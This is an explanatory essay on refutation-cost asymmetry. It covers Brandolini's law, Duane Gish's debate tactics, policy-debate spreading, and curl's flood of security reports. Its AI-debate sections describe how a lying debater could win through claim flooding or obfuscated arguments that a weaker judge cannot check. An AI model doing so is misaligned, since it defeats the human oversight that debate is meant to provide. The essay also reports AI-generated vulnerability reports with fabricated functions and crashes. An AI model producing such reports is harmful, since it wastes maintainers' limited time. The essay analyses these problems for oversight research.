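# Refutation costs and claim flooding in debates judged by humans or AI

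## Why a false claim can cost more to answer than to make

Refutation-cost asymmetry occurs when answering a false claim takes more time or effort than making it. A speaker can claim in one sentence that a vaccine causes autism. To convince the same audience that it doesn't, an opponent has to explain what the studies measured and why the paper that started the scare was fraudulent. A debater can exploit this difference by claim flooding, which means making more claims than the opponent can answer or the judge can check. In a spoken debate, claim flooding with weak or false arguments is called the Gish gallop, after the American creationist Duane Gish.

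In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show what it left out. The same problem affects AI debate, a method proposed in 2018 for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue before a judge who may be weaker than they are, and the judge's verdict is used to check an answer or to train the systems. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. If a system can win by sheer number of claims, the judge rewards volume rather than truth. It therefore matters when claim flooding succeeds, whom it exhausts, and whether limits on turns, length or the number of disputed claims can stop it.

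### Brandolini's law

The asymmetry is popularly known as Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy needed to produce it. According to the University of Sydney's *bulldust assymetry factor in fake news* (2022), he had been watching a journalist spar with a former prime minister (Marco Travaglio and Silvio Berlusconi) on a political talk show, and noticed how easily a guest could make incorrect claims and how hard they were to debunk. Scientists soon took up the phrase. Phil Williamson of the University of East Anglia used it in *Nature* in 2016 to describe what happens to researchers who argue with pseudoscientists online, but urged them to keep arguing, according to Climate Home News in *Climate scientists urged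 to fight back against ‘bullshit’*.

The law's "order of magnitude" means a factor of ten, but the law is an adage, and Brandolini had measured nothing. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* treats it as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and replaces it with the weaker statement that bullshit "often takes more energy to refute than to create". Counterexamples are easy to find. A mathematician can reject a bad proof of a famous conjecture at the first wrong line, in much less time than it took to write. There is also a selection effect. Most false claims convince nobody and are never answered, so the ones people remember refuting are those that were hard to refute.

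Despite the law's fame, actual timings are hard to find, partly because checking a claim involves several tasks. According to NYU's summary of the interview study *True or false*, professional fact-checkers first select a claim and put it in context, then consult data and outside experts, then write up the result, settle on a rating and distribute the report. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, recalled spending three days checking a YouTube video about COVID-19 that had taken 15 minutes to make. At eight hours a day, that is a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. However, this is one journalist's recollection, the video contained many claims, and the three days included writing an article that people would want to read.

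The supply of fact-checkers is not growing either. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

### The security reports sent to curl

Better figures come from curl, a software project that has kept a public record of the work it takes to answer claims. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars and televisions. Outsiders who believe they have found a security hole in it send a report, and a team of seven experienced maintainers has to decide whether the hole is real. In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them.

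By then people could use large language models to produce a convincing report without understanding the code. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes one such report in the slides of *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function it named did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugging session was made up. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If a reporter had spent ten minutes with a chatbot, the team would have spent 9 to 72 times as long on the report, which puts Brandolini's factor of ten near the bottom of the range. The ten minutes are an illustration, since nobody timed the reporters, and Stenberg's numbers are estimates.

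About 5 per cent of the reports in the first half of 2025 described real vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team had to work through 20 reports to find one, which took 30 to 240 person-hours. Stenberg classed only about 20 per cent of the submissions as "AI slop", so people also wrote many of the bad reports. Some team members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and eight slop reports had arrived in the week before the post.

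Stenberg tried or considered several ways to deter bad reports, which he described in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux and free software. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. A refundable fee for each report might have slowed the flow, but Stenberg thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, had the means to collect it. The remaining option was to remove the reward. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced this a few days before the bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

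The fabricated reports then almost disappeared. Ending the bounty may have contributed, but the AI tools were improving over the same months and curl moved its reporting off HackerOne and back again, so the timing doesn't show which change was responsible. The maintainers' workload still increased. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15 to 16 per cent of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on the queue, with more than one new report arriving on an average day, as he wrote in *The pressure* (2026). curl refused all security reports from 1 July to 3 August to give the maintainers a holiday, which Stenberg called the "summer of bliss" on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. For a stretch in October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to his newsletter *Daniel's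 week* of 24 October 2026.

The exhaustion therefore continued after the false reports had stopped. Correct reports also have to be assessed, and according to Stenberg's slides, the better ones take longer, from hours to days per issue. Checking takes the most effort, and a checker does not know in advance which claims deserve it. The same slides include figures from the security company Contrast Security for an AI scan of a business application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If each finding took an engineer 30 minutes to review, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan.

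The clearest example from a single batch came on 5 November 2026, when Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service curl had joined voluntarily, sent the project one email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), most of the reports described real bugs but wrongly classed them as vulnerabilities: 36 were ordinary bugs, 5 were vulnerabilities, 3 were not bugs at all, and 1 was so wrong that following its advice would have created the hole it warned about. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg also complained that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, even when they are accurate.

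curl has responded by spreading the work and by limiting some of what comes in. Since 26 October 2026 reporters have had to file minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg conceded in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the work per report does not shrink. A contributor may now have only two proposed code changes open at once, and curl's disclosure policy asks reporters to explain themselves briefly and in their own voice. On 5 December, with a release four days away, a further 25 findings from the same scanner went to the back of the queue, according to that day's *Daniel's week* (2026).

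### AI debate and the opposite hypothesis

Because nobody else argues against the reports that curl receives, its maintainers have to both find the flaws and pass judgment. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed separating those two jobs. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and by playing it many times against copies of itself, a system should learn which answers survive attack. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because an expert opponent looks for the flaws, and the judge has to evaluate only what the opponent finds.

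The proposal rests on the hypothesis that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which seems to reverse Brandolini's law. Whether the hypothesis holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The two claims can both be true because they describe different situations. Brandolini's law is about the effort of refuting a single falsehood in open conversation, where the speaker can change the subject. In the debate game, a liar has to keep defending the lie, and each defence needs a new statement that fits the facts the opponent already knows.

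"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither lists every consideration about beaches and weather. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one branch of it. With strong players, each statement is the best available reply to the one before, and a debater who switches to another argument (Hawaii, say) concedes the old one and should lose.

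Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, gives this a precise form. Let H be a fast procedure that stands in for the judge, and q the question. A single system that tries to convince H can settle questions for which some checkable proof x exists, written ∃x H(q, x). When two debaters alternate, the condition becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

that is, Alice has an opening such that whatever Bob says she has a reply, and so on. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false, and Bob points to it.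 Alice then splits that half, and after some twenty rounds the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Alice has in effect made a million claims, and Bob has defeated them by choosing a half twenty times. Both the theorem and the example assume that Bob can always tell which half is false.

The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to a judge network, which saw only those few pixels. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, but 74.4 per cent if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2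 and 59.7 per cent. Holding the liar to one claim therefore helped the honest debater considerably. The experiment did not test claim flooding, because the debaters could not lie about the pixels and each had a fixed number to reveal.

### A cost model and three judging rules

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the rules for judging. If Brandolini's factor of ten is taken literally, a claim that takes 10 seconds to make takes 100 seconds to refute. When each side has 600 seconds, the dishonest debater can make 60 claims. The honest debater, who defends the true answer with arguments it believes are sound, can refute 6 of them, leaving 54 unanswered. In general, if a claim takes time c to make and time r to refute, and both sides have equal time, a share 1 − c/r of the claims goes unanswered. This share doesn't depend on the length of the speeches. Doubling their length produces 120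 claims and 12 refutations, which still leaves 90% of the claims unanswered.

Suppose first that the judge treats every unanswered claim as conceded, as many judges of competitive debate do with a dropped argument. The dishonest debater then has 54 conceded claims. If any one of them would be enough to establish the conclusion, the debater could have won with 7 claims, made in 70 seconds, because the opponent has time to answer only 6.

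If the conclusion instead needs every claim, as a proof needs every step, one refutation defeats the whole argument. That takes the honest debater 100 seconds and leaves 500. Adding claims also makes an error more likely. If each claim has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, an argument with 6 claims is free of error 53 per cent of the time, and one with 60 about 0.2 per cent of the time. Careless honest debaters suffer under this rule too, because one mistake in a long and otherwise good argument loses the debate.

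Under a third rule, the judge ignores the refutations and checks k claims picked at random. If a share f of the claims is false, the chance of catching at least one lie is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. (This is approximate because the judge will not pick the same claim twice.) With half the claims false and six checks, the chance is about 98 per cent whether the debater made 60 claims or 6,000, so a crude flood of falsehoods does badly. Padding with true, harmless statements works much better, because six checks find one decisive lie hidden among 59 of them only 10 per cent of the time. Sampling also deters lying only if a debater loses the whole argument for one proven lie. If the judge merely strikes out the false claims it catches, six checks remove at most 6 claims out of 60, which is no better than what the opponent managed.

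Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how the claims bear on the conclusion. Flooding works when a debater offers its claims as independent reasons, each sufficient alone. Suppose the judge gives each of the 54 unanswered claims only a 5 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one is true is then 1 − 0.95^54, or about 94 per cent. The independence assumption is weak because claims from one unreliable speaker tend to be wrong together, but a judge in a hurry may overlook this.

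Irving and colleagues recognised this difficulty and chose a strict rule, under which a debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. They contrast this with competitive debate, which penalises a side for leaving arguments unanswered. They acknowledged that human judges might find the rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still believe the other. The rule is even harder to apply to arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece should only weaken the overall case. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence in it. They left open whether people can judge such debates.

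The curl maintainers cannot use the severe rule, because each vulnerability report is a sufficient reason to act, and one real hole endangers users however many false alarms came in the same email. Sampling fails for the same reason, so they had to read every report. If they had opened six of the 45 November reports at random and discarded the batch on finding no vulnerability, they would have had a 47 per cent chance of throwing away all five real ones.

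### What runs out

In the worked example, the honest debater knows what is wrong with all 60 claims but doesn't have the 6,000 seconds of speaking time needed to say so. A longer reply or a cap of six claims would solve the problem.

Extra time does not help a debater who cannot find the flaw. The prime-counting game assumes that Bob always knows which half is false, but Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the weaker one cannot refute. They hoped to avoid this by having a system debate a copy of itself. But even an equally strong debater may fail to refute a lie, because building a long argument with a hidden error can be easier than finding the error. Later experiments with physics questions produced such obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater could find with reasonable effort.

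The judge's attention can run out even when the opponent has answered everything. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still reach the right verdict by checking each step locally, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go between professionals. But Irving and colleagues warn that people working this way might make more mistakes. Remedies for the other shortages can make this one worse. In the example, if the honest debater gets the full 6,000 seconds, the judge must follow an hour and fifty minutes of argument instead of twenty minutes.

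## Duane Gish's debates on evolution

Duane Gish was a biochemist and the vice-president of the Institute for Creation Research, a Californian organisation that presented the biblical account of creation as science. By the spring of 1994 he had debated evolution more than 300 times, according to *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994). Eugenie Scott was an anthropologist who ran the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools. She coined the term "Gish gallop" in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), an essay she wrote to talk biologists out of accepting creationists' invitations to debate.

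In the debates Scott describes, the creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption. The biologist, who has usually prepared a lecture on Darwin, then faces a string of objections from geology, physics and chemistry. In Scott's example, the creationist takes one sentence to say that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous palaeontologist, has denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The biologist has to explain that Gould was discussing the rate of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a scientist's fame doesn't make a statement true. Many listeners lack the background to follow even this explanation. While Scott was writing, a college teacher phoned to say that her students would not believe they were made of smaller parts.

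A biologist who answers several objections well still leaves others unanswered, and Scott thought that listeners went home thinking about those. She called this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. A listener might concede that the creationist may have been wrong about radiometric dating, but still wonder why nobody answered the point about polonium halos, which are tiny radiation marks in rock that some creationists cite as proof of a sudden creation.

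However, the audience was rarely neutral. Religious groups sponsored most of the debates, and Scott tells her readers to expect church buses outside the hall. She compares the biologist to the opponents that the Harlem Globetrotters, an exhibition basketball team, beat to entertain the crowd. If most listeners already agreed with Gish when they arrived, their applause is poor evidence that the number of claims persuaded them.

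Trott watched Gish debate the astronomer Carlson Chambliss at Kutztown University in Pennsylvania on 14 March 1994, before thousands of churchgoers and perhaps 40 of Chambliss's students and colleagues. Gish mainly challenged Chambliss to explain how a butterfly could have evolved. Chambliss declined because it was not his field, and he answered very few of Gish's other claims. Trott blamed poor preparation, since Gish gave the same presentation every time and transcripts were easy to get. Preparation makes a flood of familiar claims easier to answer because the research can be done in advance, but it does not give the debater more time for rebuttal.

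### Gish's training tapes

In May 2000 Gish held a workshop in Atlanta on how to win debates against evolutionists, and his institute later sold a set of six videotapes on the subject. Frank Sonleitner describes the tapes in the National Center for Science Education's *Winning the Creation Debate* (2004). Gish recommends an opening speech of 60 minutes, a ten-minute break, a 15-minute rebuttal and a five-minute summary. He tells debaters to rehearse for time, find out about the opponent, use good slides, tell jokes and pray.

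Although the Gish gallop is named after him, Gish advises debaters, "Don't try to cover too many topics". He prefers a few powerful examples and avoids technical matters such as the age of the earth. He looks for a simple claim that needs a complicated answer. For instance, he says that rocks older than the Cambrian period contain no fossils of the ancestors of vertebrates. The opponent then has to describe the sponges, worms and molluscs that those rocks contain, and explain why an ancestor of fishes need not look like a fish. Gish also tells debaters to keep spare quotations from scientists ready in case the opponent accuses them of quoting out of context, since nobody can know the context of every quotation.

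Even within these few topics, Sonleitner, a critic of Gish, found a "seemingly unlimited series" of false statements, and remarked that time always ran out before an opponent could refute them all. Limiting the number of topics would therefore have hindered Gish little. A limit would have to apply to the claims to stop him.

### Changing the rules

Theodore Steegmann, an anthropologist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, proposed debating one specific claim, such as whether a worldwide flood probably formed the Grand Canyon in a single year. Edwords (1982) reported the idea with approval in *Creation-Evolution Debates*. A resolution this narrow prevents a speaker from changing the subject and gives the creationist something to prove. The usual resolution was that evolution explains the evidence better than creation does. Hart (2016) explains in *Mapping the Creation-Evolution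 Debate in Public Life* that this wording required the biologist to defend several sciences, while the creationist needed only to raise doubts.

Creationists resisted the change. In 1982 the biologist Karl Fezer asked Henry Morris, the institute's president, to debate whether the creation model was at least as scientific as evolution. Morris refused. A year later Gish accepted a resolution from Frederick Edwords that special creation explains the fossil record better than evolution does. Hart's judgment that this wording shifted the burden of proof is about the structure of the debate, not what the audience believed afterwards.

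Scott wanted short turns as well as limited topics. In her format, the creationist speaks for ten minutes on one issue, the biologist replies for five, and the creationist gets two more. They then swap roles. The rebuttal is half as long as the speech it answers, compared with a quarter in the format Gish preferred. If Brandolini's factor of ten applies to speaking time, though, a five-minute reply can refute only a twentieth of a ten-minute flood of claims. The format probably helps more because the audience hears the answer while they still remember the claim. Gish's institute always refused this format when it was offered, which Scott took as a sign that it would work. But the institute might also have refused because a dry format would make it harder to fill a hall.

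Gish's famous debate with the biochemist Russell Doolittle on 13 October 1981 did have short turns. They met before about 5,000 people at Liberty Baptist College in Virginia. The preacher Jerry Falwell's television programme organised the debate, and each man had 18 minutes to open, five for rebuttal and two to sum up. Doolittle had debated Gish before and had prepared thoroughly, but he lost so badly that the *Washington Post* put it on the front page. Afterwards he said, "Eighteen minutes flashed by before I ever got to my main message." Short turns hurt a speaker who has to build a complicated case as much as one who wants to flood the debate with claims. The debate had no formal resolution beyond evolution versus creation, so it tested Scott's time limits without the narrow topics she also wanted.

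Scott found radio and television easier because she could interrupt. When Gish made a claim, she could stop him and ask, "if X is so, then wouldn't you expect Y?" He then had to defend that claim before he could make another. She is drawing on her own experience, but her reasoning is sound because a question takes seconds to ask, and the person who made the claim has to do the work of answering it.

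The biologist David Milne managed something similar without interrupting, in a debate with Gish and Morris in Tucson on 12 February 1982. He put up drawings of a bird's forelimb and a small dinosaur's, with a blank sheet between them, and asked Gish to draw an intermediate form he would accept. Neither Gish nor Morris would draw one. According to Edwords, a midpoint would have looked like the limb of *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil the two men refused to call transitional. He also reported that some of their own supporters were disappointed. Edwords was a campaigner who also debated Gish, and he judged who won by applause, newspaper reports and his own view of the arguments.

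### Answering one claim thoroughly

A speaker who can't answer everything can pick the claim that is easiest to disprove and use it to discredit the rest. The anthropologist C. Loring Brace did roughly this against Gish in Ann Arbor in March 1982. He ignored most of Gish's subjects and kept to his specialty, human fossils, using slides to show passages from Gish's books and the errors and misquotations in them. Edwords thought this damaged Gish's credibility considerably.

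The claim has to be one the opponent can't disown. At Kutztown, Chambliss spent his hour attacking Henry Morris's physics, and Gish replied that Morris's beliefs were not the subject of the debate. The inference from one bad claim to the others also has to be justified. If a speaker misquotes five sources out of five, there is good reason to distrust the sixth quotation, but a mistake about Neanderthals is little reason to doubt what the speaker says about thermodynamics.

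Answering selectively also carries a risk. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that attaching warnings to some false news headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Debate listeners might similarly assume that the biologist had no objection to the claims left unanswered, which would be another way of producing Scott's "Yeah, but..." syndrome. A speaker can reduce the risk by saying that the chosen claim is only a sample. However, the study tested headlines rather than debates, and the effect may be weaker when everyone can see that time is short.

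### Naming the tactic

Some advisers recommend that the speaker describe the tactic and move on. *Trump's 'Gish Gallop' Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists*, a 2024 opinion piece in Scientific American, applied the term "Gish gallop" to Donald Trump's debate with Joe Biden that June and recommended that Kamala Harris call Trump a liar without refuting each lie. It did not test this advice. It also conceded that polls a few weeks after the debate showed no measurable effect, so it is hard to say how much the flood of claims achieved.

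The closest experimental evidence comes from Schmid and Betsch's *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2019), which reports six online experiments with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read a radio discussion in which a science denier argued against vaccination for a fictitious disease or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four versions. In one version, nobody answered the denier. In the other three, an advocate for science corrected the facts, exposed the denier's technique, or did both. For example, when the denier demanded that a vaccine be 100 per cent safe, the advocate could cite its safety record or point out that no medical product, not even aspirin, can meet that standard.

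Before and after the discussion, participants reported their attitude to the recommended behaviour and their intention to follow it. Schmid and Betsch expressed the changes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any rebuttal, against no advocate | 0.49 | 0.57 |
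| Correcting the facts, against not doing so | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Exposing the technique, against not doing so | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both together, against either alone | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Both kinds of rebuttal reduced the damage. Combining them had no clear benefit, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals in the last row include zero (−0.04 to 0.32 for attitude and −0.02 to 0.20 for intention). In the second experiment, the combination seemed to help intention slightly, but the benefit disappeared once Schmid and Betsch added control variables. In the largest experiment, with 921 participants, the estimates of the combination's benefit were very close to zero.

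A speaker short of time can therefore give one kind of answer to a claim and leave out the other. This weakens the belief that a rebuttal has to be complete, but it doesn't show that claims can safely go unanswered. In the experiments, the denier made only two arguments, and an advocate who took part replied to them. A test of claim flooding would need something like 20 claims and only enough time to answer three. Exposing a technique looks promising there because one explanation can cover many claims. Schmid and Betsch argue that deniers rely on the same five techniques across different sciences: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic. Making too many claims is not one of the five, so no advocate in these experiments called out a Gish gallop.

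Accusing an opponent of trickery can also look rude. In the third experiment, participants rated the advocate's character more negatively when he only exposed the technique. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the cause was his closing sentence, which called the denier's claims untenable, and they replaced it in the next experiment. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (2023), a later study of social media, suggests that rudeness may not matter much to the outcome.

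### Declining to debate

Scott's main advice was not to debate, because a debate suggests that scientists are divided and raises money and enthusiasm for the side that organises it. Edwords objected that the event often goes ahead anyway. In 1982 Gish could find no opponent at Berkeley, and the church sponsoring him turned down Edwords's late offer to take part, so Gish lectured alone for two hours.

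Schmid and Betsch's results support both positions, depending on whether a refusal cancels the event. An unanswered denier did the most harm, so an advocate should take part if the denier will speak anyway. But in five of the six experiments, the discussion usually did some harm even with an advocate present, and Schmid and Betsch conclude that cancelling it is better still. The experiments did not test one of Scott's concerns, that a professor's participation may attract people who would not have come to hear a creationist alone, because the audience was the same size whether or not the advocate appeared.

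Scott (2004), in *Confronting Creationism*, sets conditions for appearing with creationists: a neutral venue, a topic other than whether evolution is scientifically legitimate, and a format in which speakers have to defend what they say.

### The case for Gish

Kermit Zarley, a professional golfer and a friend of Gish, denies in Patheos' *The Gish Gallop Technique* (2023) that Gish was trying to overwhelm anyone. He writes that Gish "just had a lot of information to give out." Zarley suspects Scott of bias because she promoted atheism, but admits that he is no expert on the debates. Most of the surviving descriptions do come from Gish's opponents. Gish's advice to keep to a few topics supports Zarley's account, but his advice about spare quotations suggests that he knew how hard his claims were to check.

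A speaker with a good case can also flood an opponent with claims. Scott told Abcarian (2023), in *Why no one should ever debate Trump or RFK Jr*, that the information in a Gish gallop may be "accurate or not". She recalled the biologist Kenneth Miller using the tactic against Gish, which he did at the Tucson debate with 30 minutes of rapid-fire criticism of creationism. Miller remembers Gish complaining that this was unfair and demanding more time, which the moderator refused. Edwords also reported in 1982 that Gish shouted at the moderator, but he placed the quarrel at the end of the question period and didn't say that it was about time.

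The label can therefore be used to dismiss an honest case that rests on many points. The case for evolution is one example, with evidence from fossils, genetics, anatomy and geology. The entry *Gish gallop* on the website Wordorigins calls a torrent of accurate points "squid ink", but a listener who has no time to check the points can't tell whether they are accurate. The written debate Scott suggested would help, because an honest debater could set out 50 good points with references and readers could check any of them. She pointed to a 1996 online exchange, hosted by the television series NOVA, between Miller and Phillip Johnson, an advocate of intelligent design. She warned that creationists willing to debate in that form were becoming hard to find.

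## Speed and unanswered arguments in American college debate

Judges in American policy debate record which claims go unanswered, which Gish's listeners did not do. Policy debate is popular in both schools and colleges. Two teams of two students argue about a resolution that stays the same for a whole year. The affirmative team proposes a plan under the resolution, such as a particular prison reform. The negative team argues that the plan wouldn't work, would do harm or falls outside the resolution. Students argue both sides over a tournament, often on the same day.

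Each debater gives one long speech, which lasts eight minutes in schools (Education Week, 1994), and later a shorter rebuttal. Debaters support most of their claims by reading out quotations from published sources. The judge, often a coach or a former debater, takes notes called the flow, with one column for each speech, and writes every answer beside the argument it answers. If the space beside an argument is blank, the other side has dropped it and by convention has conceded it, however inane it was, as the former school debater McCordick (2017) complains. The convention keeps judges from helping one side by supplying the missing answer.

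### Why speed pays

Spreading is very fast speech, which debaters use to fit more arguments into a timed speech. Suppose an argument takes 80 words to make and 80 words to answer, so that refuting costs no more than claiming. In eight minutes, a team speaking at 320 words a minute makes 32 arguments. A team speaking at 160 answers 16 of them and drops the other 16. In general, if the first team speaks at speed s₁ and the second at s₂, and an argument takes a words to make and b words to answer, the share that goes unanswered is

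1 − (s₂ × a)/(s₁ × b).

The length of the speeches cancels out, as in the earlier example based on Brandolini's law. But here a difference in speed is enough to produce dropped arguments even when a and b are equal.

The fast team's next speaker can then abandon the arguments that the opponents answered well and spend the whole speech on a few that they dropped or answered badly. Abandoning an argument usually carries no penalty. But if the opponents have turned an argument against the team that raised it, for instance by showing that the plan would prevent the harm it was supposed to cause, that team has to keep defending the argument.

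A dropped argument can also gain far more weight than it deserves. Ben Lerner, a champion school debater in the 1990s, describes a typical case in his novel *The Topeka School*, excerpted on the debate website The 3NR. A boy reading evidence at 340 words a minute argues that enforcing child support would overburden the courts, that overburdened courts would lead to civil collapse, and that the collapse would end in nuclear war. If each step had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of war would be one in a thousand. But a judge who treats the whole argument as conceded has to count the plan as leading to certain war, which outweighs any benefit it might have.

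The slower team's obvious response is to speed up. Once both teams speak at 320 words a minute, neither has an advantage, but either would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone, and the judge has twice as much to follow. If nearly everyone speaks fast, speed no longer separates winners from losers, which may be why researchers found no link between tournament success and fast speech, heavy use of evidence or jargon.

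### Quotations in the championship finals

Bill Southworth's *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* (1996) reports how many quotations debaters read in final rounds of the National Debate Tournament (NDT), the college championship that began in 1947. In the 1969 final, Harvard read 32 and Houston read 30. Southworth, who debated at the tournament that year, remembers thinking the final was a big, fast debate. In 1973, each finalist read about twice as many quotations. The 1984 final between Dartmouth and Louisville contained 192, which Southworth calls another doubling, though it was only about 50% more than in 1973. Two of the 1984 rebuttals contained 15 and 11 quotations, together more than all four debaters read in either the 1949 or the 1952 final.

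Debaters also spoke faster, rising from just over 200 words a minute in 1949 to 318 in 1990. A college round contains about an hour of speeches, so the total per round rose from roughly 12,000 words to 19,000. These figures are from finals, where the most successful teams met, and ordinary rounds may have been slower.

Along with the dropped-argument convention, the growing amount of evidence was a cause. Ziegelmueller, in *The National Debate Tournament* (1996), recalls that in 1958, when the resolution was about whether employers could require union membership, most teams carried their evidence in one long file box or a small briefcase. The amount of evidence grew rapidly when the tournament adopted broader topics, such as giving the federal government more freedom to investigate and prosecute crime, because teams had to prepare for many more possible plans. Photocopiers and later computer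 searches made it easier to collect quotations, and by McCordick's time companies were selling them in bundles.

Judges added another incentive when they began reading evidence after debates. None did so when Southworth was a student. In his second year of judging he was reading some of it, and by 1975 virtually all judges read it before deciding. He thinks debaters then recognised that both the quality and the quantity of evidence mattered more. A quotation delivered too fast to understand had been worth little, but now it could still win the round if the judge read it afterwards.

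This reading could take 30 minutes to an hour, according to *Intercollegiate Forensics in the 1980s*, a paper Jim Brooks gave in 1983 after almost twenty years in debate. He thought few judges could still take notes in a fast round and follow all the arguments. He even believed that a final could be decided partly by a passage nobody had read aloud, because a debater had handed it to the judge afterwards as if it had been part of the speech. Only the debaters' time was strictly limited, so some of the work created by the extra arguments fell to the judge.

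Southworth joked in 1996 that debaters might one day send their arguments and evidence straight to the judge and the opponents without speaking. Part of that has happened. College debate went paperless in the 2010s, according to the National Debate Tournament (2020), and rounds now use shared documents containing the text of the speeches. An opponent who misses a sentence can read it on the screen, but still needs speaking time to answer it.

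### Minutes, words and claims

Debaters had a fixed time to speak, so they fit more words into each minute. The coaching site Ethos Debate advises students to keep opening speeches between 120 and 170 words a minute, or 960 to 1,360 words in eight minutes. At the 1990 finalists' speed, an eight-minute speech holds 2,544 words. A limit of 1,360 words would have removed any benefit from talking faster, which is one reason to limit words when the debater is a machine, as Google DeepMind did with its AI critics.

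Much of the growth in evidence, however, could have happened even under a word limit. Between 1949 and 1990 the number of words a minute rose by less than 60 per cent, while by Southworth's account the number of quotations rose sevenfold, so the number of words per quotation fell by more than three-quarters. Debaters must have read shorter passages, explained them less, or both. With as many quotations per word as in 1990, debaters limited to the 12,000 words of a 1949 round could still have read more than four times as many quotations as the 1949 finalists did.

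Limiting the number of claims is more direct, but someone has to decide what counts as one claim. NFA's *Lincoln-Douglas Debate* (2013), the National Forensic Association's rules for the college version of this one-against-one format, allows the negative side only one counterproposal, meaning an alternative to the affirmative's plan. This limit is easy to enforce because a counterproposal is large and recognisable. There is no similar limit on how many disadvantages the negative may claim the plan has, and a speaker can divide one objection into five or combine five into one.

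Brooks suggested adjusting the speech times instead. He proposed ten-minute main speeches and four-minute rebuttals, except for the first affirmative rebuttal, which would get six minutes. That speech is one of the hardest in policy debate because it has to answer two negative speeches in a row. Under his proposal, the speaker would still have had only six minutes to answer 14 minutes of negative speeches.

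### Slower formats

Some coaches left NDT debate and in 1971 founded what became the Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA). Simerly's *Speak a new world!* describes its aim as a balance between analysis, evidence and delivery. Brooks thought the founders had reacted "almost solely" against the way NDT debaters spoke, and he complained that "talk slower and use humor" was not a theory of debate. In 1983 he still found CEDA's delivery at least understandable to a general audience, so the change of style had lasted a decade.

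Perez (2023), in *International Public Debate at a Critical Pedagogical Juncture*, describes how CEDA outgrew the NDT by the 1980s and then came to resemble it. By 1995 much of the NDT community had crossed over to CEDA and brought its habits along. CEDA now calls itself the primary national association for college policy debate and helps set the topic that NDT teams debate. In 1997, dissatisfied coaches founded the International Public Debate Association, which includes members of the public among its judges. At a 2021 conference, one panellist reported that fast talking and jargon were appearing there too.

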